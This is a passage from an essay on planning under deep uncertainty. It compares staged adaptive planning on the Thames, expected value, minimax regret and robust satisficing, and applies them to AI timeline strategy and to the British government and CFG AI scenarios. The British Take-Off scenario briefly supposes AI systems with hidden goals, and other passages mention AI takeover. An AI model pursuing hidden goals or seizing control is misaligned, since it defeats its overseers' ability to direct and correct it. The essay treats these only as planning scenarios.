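As a signpost, the number of barrier closures is easy to count and bears directly on whether the system can cope, but it varies so much with long tidal cycles and the weather that a real trend could go undetected for decades. Carbon Brief reported a steady increase, from four closures in the 1980s to 35 in the 1990s and more than 100 from 2000 to early 2014. Yet the Agency found no statistically significant increase in the annual figures up to 2020. Only three years had more than 10 closures, with 24, 20 and 50.

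Even the year with 50 closures was weak evidence about sea level. Of the 43 closures up to 18 February 2014, 38 were to relieve flooding from the river after heavy rain, and five were for high tides. A planner who treated 50 closures as an automatic trigger would have started raising walls because of a wet winter. The Agency avoids this by using an average. It works out when that average will reach 50 by using the level of ordinary high tides, which changes more smoothly.

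Haasnoot and colleagues similarly recommend signposts that change gradually, such as sea level, population and land use, because the largest river floods are so rare and variable that a few decades of records aren't enough to tell whether they are getting worse. The drawback is that a gradual signpost may be only loosely connected to the danger. For example, a river can produce a disastrous flood while its average flow barely changes.

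Sea level at Southend, at the mouth of the estuary, is a very clear signal for planners. It rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year after 1990. If the later rate continued, the sea would be about 40 cm higher in 2100 than in 1990. The Agency plans for 1.15 m, the highest of the official projections, because so much is at risk in London and the rise may continue to accelerate. Its deadlines therefore depend mostly on a projection, and it uses the gauges as a check.

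Staged planning reduces the need for prediction but cannot remove it. Planners on the Thames in 2026 can leave open how high the sea will be in 2120, but they need a rough forecast for the thirty years it takes to build a barrier. By the time gauge readings showed clearly whether one was needed, it would be too late to start. The method works best when the lead time is short compared with the time the danger takes to grow.

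### The price of open options

Some actions make others pointless or impossible. On the IJsselmeer, a government that invests in large pumps to keep the lake at its present level can no longer expect to store more water by letting the lake rise with the sea. A government that has invested heavily in higher lake levels would have little reason to ask farmers to change their crops as well. A pathway map shows these conflicts before a government commits to an action, but only the conflicts that the mapmakers have thought of.

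Land is the scarce resource on the Thames. The Agency has marked out areas of interest at Long Reach (4 square kilometres) and Gravesend Reach (7 square kilometres), and must secure sites there by 2050. Until it chooses, it needs rights to land for every option, including the marshes that would store flood water. Demand for land along the estuary is very high, so each year of delay keeps some of it from other uses. Further upstream, the Agency has warned against ground-floor homes in developments near the present barrier, and this disappointed residents who had hoped for low buildings.

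Flexibility can also move a risk from one group to another. To make the barrier last, the Agency intends to stop using it against smaller river floods by 2035. That would avoid many closures, but flood risk will rise in parts of west London, where the Agency has promised to work with residents on other measures.

Practitioners try to limit these costs by combining preparation with work that is needed anyway. For example, a Dutch engineer who replaces an old sluice can design the new one for a higher lake at little extra cost. Practitioners also drop an option once it is clearly worse than the rest. The Agency's experience suggests being careful not to do this too soon, because two of its four leading options would have been dropped in 2012.

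### When nobody acts on the trigger

A trigger works only if someone with money and authority acts on it. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2014) counted more than 3,000 ownerships along 330 km of walls and embankments. The Agency looks after only 12% of the fixed defences, or 39% by length. An 1879 act allows it to repair neglected walls in London and bill the owner, but elsewhere it has no express power to force owners to do the work. According to Rosanes's account of the Financial Times report, some officials doubt that raising the upstream walls is feasible, because so many landowners would have to take part.

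The parts of the plan depend on each other. The same report projected that the barrier would close 50 times a year by 2035. If that is an average, the system will reach the threshold for higher upstream walls fifteen years before the walls are due. The barrier would then wear out even faster and need replacing even earlier.

Money is a further obstacle, because government grants will not cover the cost and require the people who benefit to contribute. In 2023 the Agency promised a strategy by 2025 for closing the funding gap. When the £20 billion estimate appeared in August 2026, no one had settled how to pay for a new barrier.

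Haasnoot and colleagues add that politicians sometimes keep their targets vague. Without a definite target there is no tipping point, so it is never clear that anyone has failed to act. They suggest working out what several possible targets would imply and using the results to start a debate about which one to adopt. They also count it as an advantage that a pathway map shows a reluctant government how long it can postpone a decision. That may persuade ministers to take the method seriously, but it also gives them an official reason to do nothing until the last safe year, and the estimate of that year for the Thames may have been wrong by a decade or more.

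As on the Colorado, there is no rival plan to compare with London's, so it is hard to say whether staged planning has done better than the alternatives would have. At the reviews, officials have revised dates and reopened options when the evidence changed, which many public bodies fail to do. But the reviews don't yet show that a government will spend billions of pounds because an indicator has reached a set value.

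Dutch planners don't rely on the indicator alone. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend designing the next stage in advance so that it is ready when people will support it, for example during a drought, when voters can see the low water. The design needs to be ready by then because support may fade when the drought ends.

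## The case for weighing futures by probability and influence

Even staged plans need a rough forecast for the years it takes to carry out the next step. People who favour expected value think every method for deep uncertainty relies on forecasts, whether or not its users write them down. A planner calculates a strategy's expected value by multiplying its result in each future by the probability of that future and adding up the products. Supporters accept that any probabilities for AI will be rough, but they argue that planners already judge likelihood when they decide which futures to consider, and that colleagues can correct those judgements only if planners state them.

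### Beliefs in the choice of futures

RDM analysts usually say they test strategies in "plausible" futures, which means they have set other futures aside as too unlikely to matter. A team testing AI strategies might include a future in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and another in which it does so in 2045, but leave out one in which a solar storm destroys most of the world's data centres next year. The omission is sensible only because such a storm is very improbable, so the team has used a probability without stating it.

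The number of futures of each kind also affects the result, as the mostly historical river flows in the Colorado study showed. Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds gives each future the same weight, which works exactly as an equal probability would. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, point out that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this in 1972, in what may be the classic paper on robustness in operations research. Their measure was the share of acceptable long-run outcomes that an initial decision leaves within reach. It ranks decisions the same way as an expected-value calculation that treats all outcomes as equally likely and values each at 1 if acceptable and 0 if not.

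### Three strategies in three futures

Minimax regret, the rule of choosing the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, involves no counting and seems to need no probabilities. Suppose that a foundation can pay for work tailored to fast AI progress (A), long-term research (B) or a mixture (C), and that AI may progress fast, progress slowly or stall. The invented scores below measure how much each strategy improves on doing nothing, with regret in brackets:

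| | Fast | Slow | Stalled | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tailored to fast progress | 60 (0) | 20 (60) | 10 (60) | 60 |
| B: long-term research | 5 (55) | 80 (0) | 70 (0) | 55 |
| C: mixed | 45 (15) | 55 (25) | 45 (25) | 25 |

Minimax regret picks the mixture by a wide margin. To compare this with expected value, let p be the probability of fast progress and split the rest evenly between the slow and stalled futures. The expected values are then:

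- A: 15 + 45p
- B: 75 − 70p
- C: 50 − 5p

Long-term research is best when p, the chance of fast progress, is below about 0.38, the mixture is best between there and 0.70, and the tailored work is best above that. A board that chooses the mixture is acting as if it put the chance of fast progress between 38% and 70%. If its members all think the chance is 20%, the mixture gives them an expected 49 points, while long-term research would give them 61. They may be willing to give up 12 points for protection against the worst case, but they will not know they are doing so unless they calculate the difference.

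Under minimax regret, a very unlikely future can also determine the choice. If we add a fourth future, with a one-in-a-million chance, in which A scores 100 and both B and C score 0, the largest regret for B and C becomes 100. A's is still 60, so the rule switches to A, even though expected values change by no more than a ten-thousandth of a point. Most analysts would rightly exclude the fourth future as too unlikely, but their choice would then depend on a judgement of probability.

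As with the two trustees who disagreed about early AI, nobody needs an exact value of p. Small mistakes near a threshold do little harm, because the strategies on either side of it have nearly the same value there. If the right figure is 45% and the foundation uses 35%, it will choose long-term research and lose about 4 points. Large mistakes do much more harm: if the right figure is 80% and the foundation uses 20%, it will make the same choice and lose 32 points.

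Robalino and Lempert charted the same kind of threshold, so in practice the two schools can often use the same chart. The schools disagree about what to do when people's beliefs fall on both sides of a threshold. Supporters of expected value think the planner should settle on a best estimate and act on it, while many DMDU practitioners would look for a strategy that people on both sides can accept.

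### Where action makes the most difference

Some people plan for early AI without thinking it the likeliest case. They weigh each future by its probability multiplied by the difference that their own work would make there. In symbols, the value of strategy s is

V(s) = sum over f of p(f) × [U(s, f) − U(0, f)]

where U(0, f) is the result in future f if the planner does nothing. Subtracting that term does not change the ranking of strategies, because it is the same for all of them. But it stops planners from spending money on a future merely because it is likely or important, when events there would go much the same way without them.

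Suppose a grant aimed at early AI would lower the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points if AI comes early, because few other people would have had time to work on the problem. A grant of the same size aimed at late AI would lower the risk by 1 point if AI comes late. If early AI has a 25% chance, the first grant lowers the risk by 0.25 × 4 = 1 point on average, and the second by 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 points. The foundation should therefore plan for early AI even though late AI is three times as likely. This is one way to justify nearcasting, though a nearcaster need not put a number on either probability or influence.

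The same reasoning changes the thresholds in the table. If governments would do about half of the useful work themselves in the futures where AI progress is slow or stalls, every score in those two futures falls by half. Long-term research is then best only when p is below 0.24, and the tailored work becomes best when p is above 0.54. Someone who puts the chance of fast progress at 30% should now switch from long-term research to the mixture, even though their beliefs about dates haven't changed.

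The forum post *Timelines to what?* applies the argument to a person deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028. The post assumes the degree makes each later year of work 40% more useful through 2036. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two options would be equally good, since seven ordinary years equal five years at 1.4 times the value. But the arrival date is uncertain, and the decisions that matter most may come before or after it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly endorsed the spread of important decisions in the second column below. The post multiplies each share by a guess at how much more or less one person can achieve in that period, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

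| Period | Share of important decisions | Influence multiplier | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Before the multipliers are applied, the degree scores slightly higher than starting work at once, with 63 points against 60. A person who starts at once is present for all 60 points' worth of decisions. A student misses the first 15 points, but the degree makes the remaining 45 count 1.4 times as much. After the multipliers are applied, starting at once scores 87 and the degree about 61.

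The author took the multipliers from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong. But starting work at once is better whenever the multiplier for the years before 2029 exceeds 1.2, so the advice would hold even if the true figure were 1.5 instead of 3. The assumed 40% benefit of the degree deserves at least as much scrutiny, because if the degree doubled a person's usefulness, studying first would be roughly as good as starting work at once, even with the multipliers.

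### Influence over late AI

The usual reasons for expecting more influence over AI that arrives early are that fewer people will have worked on the problem and that planners already know which companies, techniques and politicians will be involved. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor give counterarguments in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought, which studies how the world could handle the arrival of advanced AI. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources two to six times. Researchers would also understand the problem better, and a slower takeoff could give them time to use human-level AI systems for safety work.

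MacAskill and Taylor think that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise be good, and that how good it would be depends on when AI arrives. The argument for early AI tends to leave this out. They each estimated the chances of avoiding several other failures, such as a handful of people seizing control of the world's resources, and multiplied them to score the future. If AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, Taylor's scores are 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and MacAskill's are 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The biggest factor against 2027 is extreme concentration of power, while for 2045 it is a larger role for authoritarian governments.

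The 2035 future is thus worth 29% more than the 2027 one by Taylor's figures and 54% more by MacAskill's. Leaving probabilities aside, someone should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least that much more in that future. If they also think 2035 is twice as likely, they would need to reduce the risk about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in 2027 as in 2035. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers who can start immediately probably meet the first threshold, which ignores probabilities. They advise funders to focus on 2035 because money takes longer to spend well. For people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, they tentatively suggest focusing on scenarios of ten years or more.

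Their advice varies because it depends on what a person can do as well as when AI will arrive. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) thinks nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date, and that taking that uncertainty seriously matters even more for a field's combined portfolio than for one person's plans. A young researcher can reasonably bet a career on AI arriving in 2035 if enough others are preparing for it to arrive in 2027.

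Estimates of influence are harder to check than forecasts of dates. Within a few years people will know whether AI research was automated in 2027, but no comparable event will show whether a particular grant lowered the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points or by 1. People also have a motive to overestimate their influence in the futures that suit the work they already do, so an influence multiplier of 3 deserves more suspicion than a 15% probability from the same person.

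### How an unchosen option changes the answer

Minimax regret can give strange results because regret depends on which strategies are available. Suppose someone proposes an emergency programme (D) that would score 110 if AI progressed fast and 0 otherwise. Adding D raises the regret of the other three strategies by 50 in the fast future.

| | Fast | Slow | Stalled | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
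| A: tailored to fast progress | 60 (50) | 20 (60) | 10 (60) | 60 |
| B: long-term research | 5 (105) | 80 (0) | 70 (0) | 105 |
| C: mixed | 45 (65) | 55 (25) | 45 (25) | 65 |
| D: emergency programme | 110 (0) | 0 (80) | 0 (70) | 80 |

Minimax regret now picks A, the tailored work. The foundation rejects the emergency programme, but adding it to the list makes the foundation switch from the mixture to the strategy it had previously ranked last, even though neither of those two options has changed. With expected value, the foundation would adopt the programme if p were above about 0.43, but the programme's presence on the list would never make it switch from the mixture to the tailored work.

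Elections have the same problem when a candidate who cannot win changes the result. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with a technology subsidy, and 40% want the tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly, and the tax alone then wins with 40% against 30% for each version. Policy options are especially easy to split, because an official can divide almost any proposal into several ways of carrying it out. A rule whose answer depends on how the options are listed is therefore a poor guide to important decisions.

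Mogensen and Thorstad's remedy is to judge every strategy against a fixed threshold. If 40 points count as good enough, the mixture passes in all three futures, whether or not the emergency programme is an option. Lempert, Popper and Bankes defended regret in their 2003 book by arguing that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish beside the alternatives. An official who has to face an inquiry has reason to care about this, but it has more to do with the official's reputation than with the public's welfare.

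The fixed threshold has another advantage over regret when assessing catastrophes. If the Earth were heading for a runaway greenhouse effect that nobody could stop, every strategy would do equally badly and so have zero regret, but people would still call the result a catastrophe.

### The debate over robust satisficing

Robust satisficing means choosing the option that gives a good-enough result in the widest range of circumstances. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) proposed it as a standard of rational choice, not only a useful practical rule, for situations in which people who try to maximise utility may be deceiving themselves. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the rule has its own justification or whether its appeal depends on the probability theory it is supposed to replace.

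The philosopher John Broome advises climate planners to do their best with probabilities and then maximise expected value. But a policy that is best by one person's guess may be disastrous by other estimates that fit the evidence equally well. Some philosophers therefore represent a planner's beliefs as a committee whose members each hold a different exact probability, none of which the evidence rules out.

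The committee then needs a way to decide. Suppose its members' estimates of p, the chance of fast progress, cover every value from 0.2 to 0.8, and they are choosing among the original three strategies.

- A rule that permits any strategy that is best for at least one member would permit all three, so it gives no guidance.
- A rule that permits only a strategy that is best for every member would permit none.
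- A rule that compares each strategy's lowest expected value would pick the mixture, with 46 against 24 for the tailored work and 19 for long-term research, but it takes account only of the most extreme members.

Robust satisficing gives weight to the members in between. If an expected value of 45 is good enough, the tailored work satisfies members who put p above two-thirds, long-term research satisfies those who put it below 43%, and the mixture satisfies everyone. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Approval voting avoids the split vote that defeated the combined climate policy, since most people who like one version would approve of the other too. They concede that a voting system with no threshold might do better still.

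The objection is that "most members" has no clear meaning until someone decides how much each member counts. The committee has infinitely many members between 0.2 and 0.8, so a planner cannot count them. Suppose the planner weights members by how likely each is to be right, and gives equal weight to equal stretches of that range. The average of their probabilities is then 0.5. But a planner who can calculate that average has a single probability of fast progress, and could have used it to maximise expected value from the start. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this difficulty decades ago for any theory that assigns probabilities to probabilities.

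Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that vague evidence may call for a vague belief, represented by the whole committee, with no single correct member. The weights then measure how widely a strategy is acceptable, not any member's chance of being right, so averaging them into one probability would be a mistake. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, partly because DMDU writers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct value exists. The reply also covers only committees of probabilities, whereas RDM analysts more often count futures, and exactly one future will happen. Weights on futures therefore look very much like ordinary probabilities, so the objection is hardest to answer for the most common form of the method.

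*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* grants much of this but defends DMDU methods as practical procedures for institutions, similar to rules of thumb for people. Expected value may be the right standard for judging decisions but a bad method for making them. People who calculated the consequences before every act towards their families would probably have worse family lives than people who acted out of love. Similarly, an institution that tries to assign a probability to everything may spend more than it can afford on a model that overfits limited data. Under very deep uncertainty, reputable consultants often refuse to build such a model.

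Another part of this defence is that the table leaves out the work of coming up with its three strategies and three futures. RDM includes a search for better strategies, whereas an expected-value calculation can only compare the strategies already listed. A foundation that had considered only A and B would have learned from the calculation which to prefer, but not that a mixture was possible.

RDM's weak point is that there is little evidence it improves decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that the methods are too new for anyone to have seen the long-run effects of decisions made with them, and that the uncertainty would not be so deep if we knew which procedures work over such periods. Expected-value calculations about the distant future have no better record, so this evidence cannot settle the dispute.

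### When a precise probability is arbitrary

Dividing probability evenly isn't neutral, even when people know very little, because the result depends on how they describe the possibilities. If the foundation lists fast, slow and stalled progress separately, fast progress gets one-third, which favours long-term research. If it treats slow and stalled progress as one possibility, fast progress gets one-half, and the mixture comes out best. Counting the futures in which a strategy succeeds has the same fault. With a threshold of 50 points, long-term research passes in two futures out of three and the tailored work in one. If an analyst divides the fast future into "fast with one leading company" and "fast with several", each passes in two out of four.

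A small piece of new evidence can show that someone never really believed the exact probability they gave. A trustee might say that the chance of fast progress is 50%, then hear that a new chip factory will open two months late, which makes fast progress slightly less likely. If she had meant exactly 50%, she should now give a slightly lower figure, but she will probably feel just as comfortable with 50%. In that case, her 50% stood for a range that she had no honest basis for narrowing.

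MacAskill and Taylor work closely together and agree on most of the relevant considerations, yet for the 2027 future Taylor put the chance that people with good enough values end up in charge at 57%, and MacAskill put it at 16%. Taylor describes several of her figures as guesses whose reasoning she cannot spell out. They also say that if they had made the estimates on another day, they might easily have found that the future is best if AI comes early. They therefore ask readers to focus less on the numbers than on the idea that the quality of the future matters.

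That is a fair defence of stating numbers that nobody should trust very far. The two of them learned from the estimates that they disagreed mainly about values, and the estimates changed their minds about whether longer timelines are better. But if the ranking of the three futures can change from one day to the next, no one should redirect a career or a budget because of it. In such cases a planner can keep the range and check whether any strategy is acceptable across all of it. The mixture is acceptable for the foundation, since its expected value stays between 46 and 49 as p goes from 0.2 to 0.8.

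Robustness has arbitrary numbers of its own, though, since someone still has to choose the threshold and the limits of the range.

### Measures of robustness that disagree

Planners also have to choose what to measure. The table compares the original three strategies on five common measures, with all futures weighted equally where a measure needs weights.

| Measure | A: tailored to fast | B: long-term research | C: mixed | Choice |
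|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score | 10 | 5 | 45 | C |
| Largest regret | 60 | 55 | 25 | C |
| Average regret | 40 | 18 | 22 | B |
| Futures scoring at least 40 | 1 | 2 | 3 | C |
| Futures scoring at least 50 | 1 | 2 | 1 | B |

The mixture ranks the same by worst score and by largest regret, but the other two strategies swap places. Readers would learn very little from a report that called one of these strategies "the most robust" without naming the measure.

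Studies have found that different measures of robustness can rank the same policies differently. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2018 review by McPhail and colleagues that sorted these measures into four families, based on expected value, the spread and shape of results, regret, and satisficing. Measures based on regret tend to agree with one another, a finding the paper attributes to both the 2018 review and a 2015 paper on water planning by Herman and colleagues. Satisficing measures may give a quite different order. Agreement among several measures is therefore stronger evidence when they come from different families. Simulations cannot settle which family to use, because the choice is a value judgement about what the planner most wants to avoid.

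### Minimax regret across 100 climate models

Rennels and colleagues applied minimax regret to the question of how quickly the world should cut carbon dioxide emissions, one of the largest disputes over models. Economists study this question with models that link the climate and the economy, but the models disagree about how warming harms growth, how population and income will change, and how much it costs to cut emissions. They combined five accounts of society's development, two climate models, two sets of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of economic damage, which produced 100 models.

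For each of the 100 models, the researchers found the path of emission cuts that would be best if that model were true. They then tested each of these 100 policies in all 100 models and calculated the regret each time. Ordinary uncertainties inside a model, such as the sensitivity of the climate, had agreed probability distributions, so the researchers averaged over them and used regret only for uncertainty about which model was true.

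The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80% of the 100 policies take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. Under the chosen policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C depending on which model is true. Across all 10,000 combinations, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches as high as 5°C.

The result favours fast cuts because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. In the worst cases the ratio is about fifteen. The largest regrets come from a damage estimate by Burke and colleagues, in which warming slows economic growth and the losses build up year after year. A planner who thinks that estimate is probably wrong may still want to guard against the possibility that it is right. But how far the planner goes depends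 on the decision to include the estimate, and supporters of expected value want people to state such judgements.

The researchers had to make another such judgement about the same estimate. Over several centuries, it implied that warming would make cold countries such as Mongolia, Iceland and Finland thousands of times richer than they would otherwise be. They considered this unreasonable and capped the gains at 500% of each country's projected income. The cap was sensible, but it shows that somebody has to decide how far to trust a model before its worst case can guide a policy.

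Rennels and colleagues also looked for the policy that does best on average when all 100 models are equally likely. It reaches zero nearly thirty years later than the robust policy, and they present this difference as the effect of moving from expected value to avoiding regret. But much of the gap seems to come from allowing more policies into the comparison, not from a different attitude to regret. The slower policy came from a separate search that was not limited to the 100 candidate policies. With equal weights, a policy's average regret is a fixed amount minus its average welfare, so the candidate with the lowest average regret also has the highest average welfare. Rennels and colleagues identified that candidate, and it too reaches zero in 2050.

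All of these policies are also fixed in advance, up to the year 2300, so none of them changes the pace of cuts as people learn which damage estimate is more accurate. The researchers leave that problem for later work. A policy that began with fast cuts and slowed them if the damage proved mild might have less regret than any of the 100.

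## The case for a few written scenarios and policies that suit all of them

Rennels and colleagues could test 100 policies in 100 models because climate economists had already built most of the parts. An official who has to advise a minister on AI next month has no such models and, usually, no probabilities that colleagues would accept. Many governments and think tanks therefore still look for policies that do acceptably in very different futures, but use a handful of written scenarios instead of simulation, and expert judgement instead of calculation. A small team can do this work, and a minister can read the result in an afternoon.

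Planning for several scenarios has become common. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has written scenarios for AI progress to 2030 that range from a plateau to an acceleration. The OECD considers the evidence too weak to rule any of them out. Xavier concludes that public bodies need rules they could use whether progress slows, continues or speeds up.

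### From uncertainties to stories

Scenario writers usually begin with critical uncertainties, which are very important factors that nobody can predict. They give each factor a few possible values, list the combinations, discard those that make no sense, and turn some of the rest into narratives.

The number of scenarios grows quickly as factors are added, as Convergence Analysis, an AI risk research group, explained in 2024. Three possible dates for AGI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe give nine scenarios, which a person can think through one by one. Unaided reasoning usually fails between four and six factors. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether the EU could still enforce its competition law as AI develops, had five factors and 486 combinations, so they examined each factor separately. This can hide interactions. For example, someone might want AGI to come late if safety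 is hard to achieve, but early if it is easy. Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations, so they surveyed experts about each factor and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers. Their scenarios therefore depend on expert forecasts, which scenario planning was supposed to make less important.

The British government uses only a few scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how officials and more than 70 experts built a first set in 2023. They chose five critical uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They then checked every outcome against every other, a technique called morphological analysis, and removed the combinations that were implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

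The office worked on the new set, published in June 2026, with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The office now uses six uncertainties, each with a scale from 1 to 5: capability, access to models, security, adoption, worker displacement, and global cooperation.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Work | Security and cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | losses in certain roles and sectors | defences contain most harm |
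| Open Frontier | the same | considerable losses | widespread misuse of freely available models |
| Augmented Growth | matches most people at most cognitive tasks | many new jobs | mostly secure, with shared standards among allies |
| Transformation Economy | the same | unemployment at recession levels | generally safe systems, little cooperation |
| Take-Off | beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | widespread losses | an arms race, and AI systems with hidden goals |

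Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability but differ on security (4 against 2) and access (3 against 5). A department comparing them can see that slow progress might still be dangerous. Even the lowest capability score means a great deal of progress, since AI writes nearly all code in both scenarios.

The scenarios include no action by the British government, so that departments can add a policy and work out what it would change. The office did not estimate how likely each one is. It expects the real future to mix elements of several or shift from one to another.

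The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, considered 25 factors and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definite threshold. For example, the answer on automated research is yes if AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. CFG discarded those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories over several months with 20 outside experts.

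Choosing which scenarios to discard matters at least as much as writing the rest. CFG ruled out an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments in any world without automated AI research, because it thought neither government would then give AI such priority. That judgement removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The British team seems to have been less sure. In its Open Frontier scenario, AI research is not fully automated, yet the world has split into American and Chinese spheres and state cyberwarfare is escalating. CFG also left out worlds in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set small. It did not consider such worlds unlikely, but anyone who uses the set to judge whether governments should support open models will find none of them in it.

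### Twenty policies for Europe

CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, progress slows and AI proves useful only in narrow applications. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete. In Diplomacy, countries reach an agreement after a serious incident or strong evidence of danger. In Takeoff, AI automates its own development.

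The think tank then looked for policies that Europe could adopt in all five scenarios. According to CFG's *AI Preparedness*, it started with more than forty proposals, mostly from its own earlier work. Seven staff members separately rated each proposal from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. To judge robustness, they described how the proposal would fare in each scenario and where it might backfire. They also recorded how confident they were in recommending it and picked their ten favourites. The team kept twenty proposals that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and favourites. If three or more people saw serious risks in particular scenarios, the team marked the proposal as potentially controversial but did not necessarily drop it.

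Six of the twenty received the highest rating for urgency:

- a unified European capital market;
- technical experts in government at close to industry pay;
- special zones with fast permits for data centres;
- AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure;
- research on making models harder to misuse;
- basic research on AI safety.

Hiring AI experts is a strong example of a policy that suits every scenario. Governments need people who understand AI to assess risks in Takeoff, design inspections in Diplomacy, regulate dominant companies in Big AI and manage everyday use in Plateau, and much the same people could do all of this work. CFG cites a Dutch government report on AI that took three and a half years to write, came out three weeks before ChatGPT and did not mention language models. A government with better advisers would probably have been less surprised, whatever happened next.

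Other ratings are harder to accept. CFG warns that a policy can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another, but in its twenty summaries of robustness it never names a future in which the policy would do harm. The lowest ratings are phrases such as "less urgent" and "less relevant". Fast permits for data centres get the top rating in both Arms Race and Takeoff because Europe would need its own computing power. But more data centres could also add another competitor to a race, or speed up systems that nobody can control, as critics of Plan A feared would happen if its treaty collapsed. CFG may have good answers to this, but the ratings don't include them.

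The same organisation wrote the scenarios, assembled most of the proposals and judged them. It also set a loose standard, since a policy passes if it contributes meaningfully to Europe's position. Convergence Analysis suggests a stricter test, in which planners ask whether, within each scenario, a strategy blocks a specific route to catastrophe (a "threat model") or completes a specific route to safety (a "theory of victory"). The group also wants a route to safety to keep lowering the risk over time. A steady 1% chance of catastrophe each year amounts to about a 63% chance over a century, so a policy that only held the annual risk at 1% would probably fail within that time.

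### Scoring a "CERN for AI"

One of the twenty proposals is an international research institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would have computing power comparable to that of the leading companies and would mainly study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy. CFG calls it critical in Arms Race and Diplomacy, highly valuable in Takeoff, important in Big AI and still valuable in Plateau. It gives the proposal the middle rating for urgency and political feasibility, and the highest for difficulty.

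These ratings show that people with opposite expectations about AI could support the institution for different reasons. Someone who expects a takeoff may want it to try approaches to safety that the companies neglect, while someone who expects a plateau may want Europe to have a strong research centre. The proposal doesn't depend on a single forecast, unlike a plan that only makes sense in 2027.

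But the ratings describe the institution once it is built. CFG says that in Takeoff, Europe could not build the capacity it needs fast enough once rapid progress had begun. It also cites a European Commission finding that permits for data centres can take more than 48 months. If governments approved the institution in January 2027 and it needed a new data centre, it might not even have a permit until 2031. The special zones, another of the twenty proposals, are supposed to cut the wait to months, so the institution's value in Takeoff depends on whether governments create the zones first. CFG insists that its proposals work as a system and that governments should not pick and choose among them, but it acknowledges that its scoring leaves out the connections between them.

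The ratings also cannot show whether the institution is the best use of the money. CFG recommends grants for safety research as well, through bodies that can pay quickly, such as the European Research Council. Suppose the same budget could fund either the institution or the grants, and the institution would open too late to help much in a takeoff. The invented scores below measure improvement over doing nothing, with regret in brackets.

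| | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | 20 (10) | 40 (0) | 60 (0) | 60 (0) | 5 (30) | 30 |
| Grants | 30 (0) | 35 (5) | 40 (20) | 40 (20) | 35 (0) | 20 |

Both options help in all five futures, so both would pass a qualitative test of robustness. The grants are better when the options are compared by largest regret. But if the institution opened in time and scored 50 in Takeoff, its largest regret would fall to 10 and it would be the better choice. The decision therefore depends on the institution's opening date, which the scoring did not include.

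Size raises a similar problem. CFG says the institution must be large, because a small one would probably have negligible influence. A government that liked the ratings but provided a tenth of the budget could still claim to have adopted a robust policy. Writing out who does what, and when, as the AI Futures Project does, would quickly expose this kind of failure. A team could do this for each of the twenty proposals in a page or two.

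### Preparing too early or too late

Much of the argument for policies that suit every scenario rests on comparing two mistakes, as Sarma and colleagues do. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, dangerous systems may be in use without safeguards, and everyone will be able to see what went wrong. If it arrives in 2050 and governments began preparing in the 2020s, they will have paid early for testing facilities, skilled staff and monitoring that would have been useful anyway. On this view, planners should prepare for the early date.

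The opposing argument is that preparing too early does real harm that is hard to see. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on present ones. Hasty rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, or stop people from using AI defensively. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Comparing mistakes can also justify almost any precaution, because its supporters can always point to a possible catastrophe.

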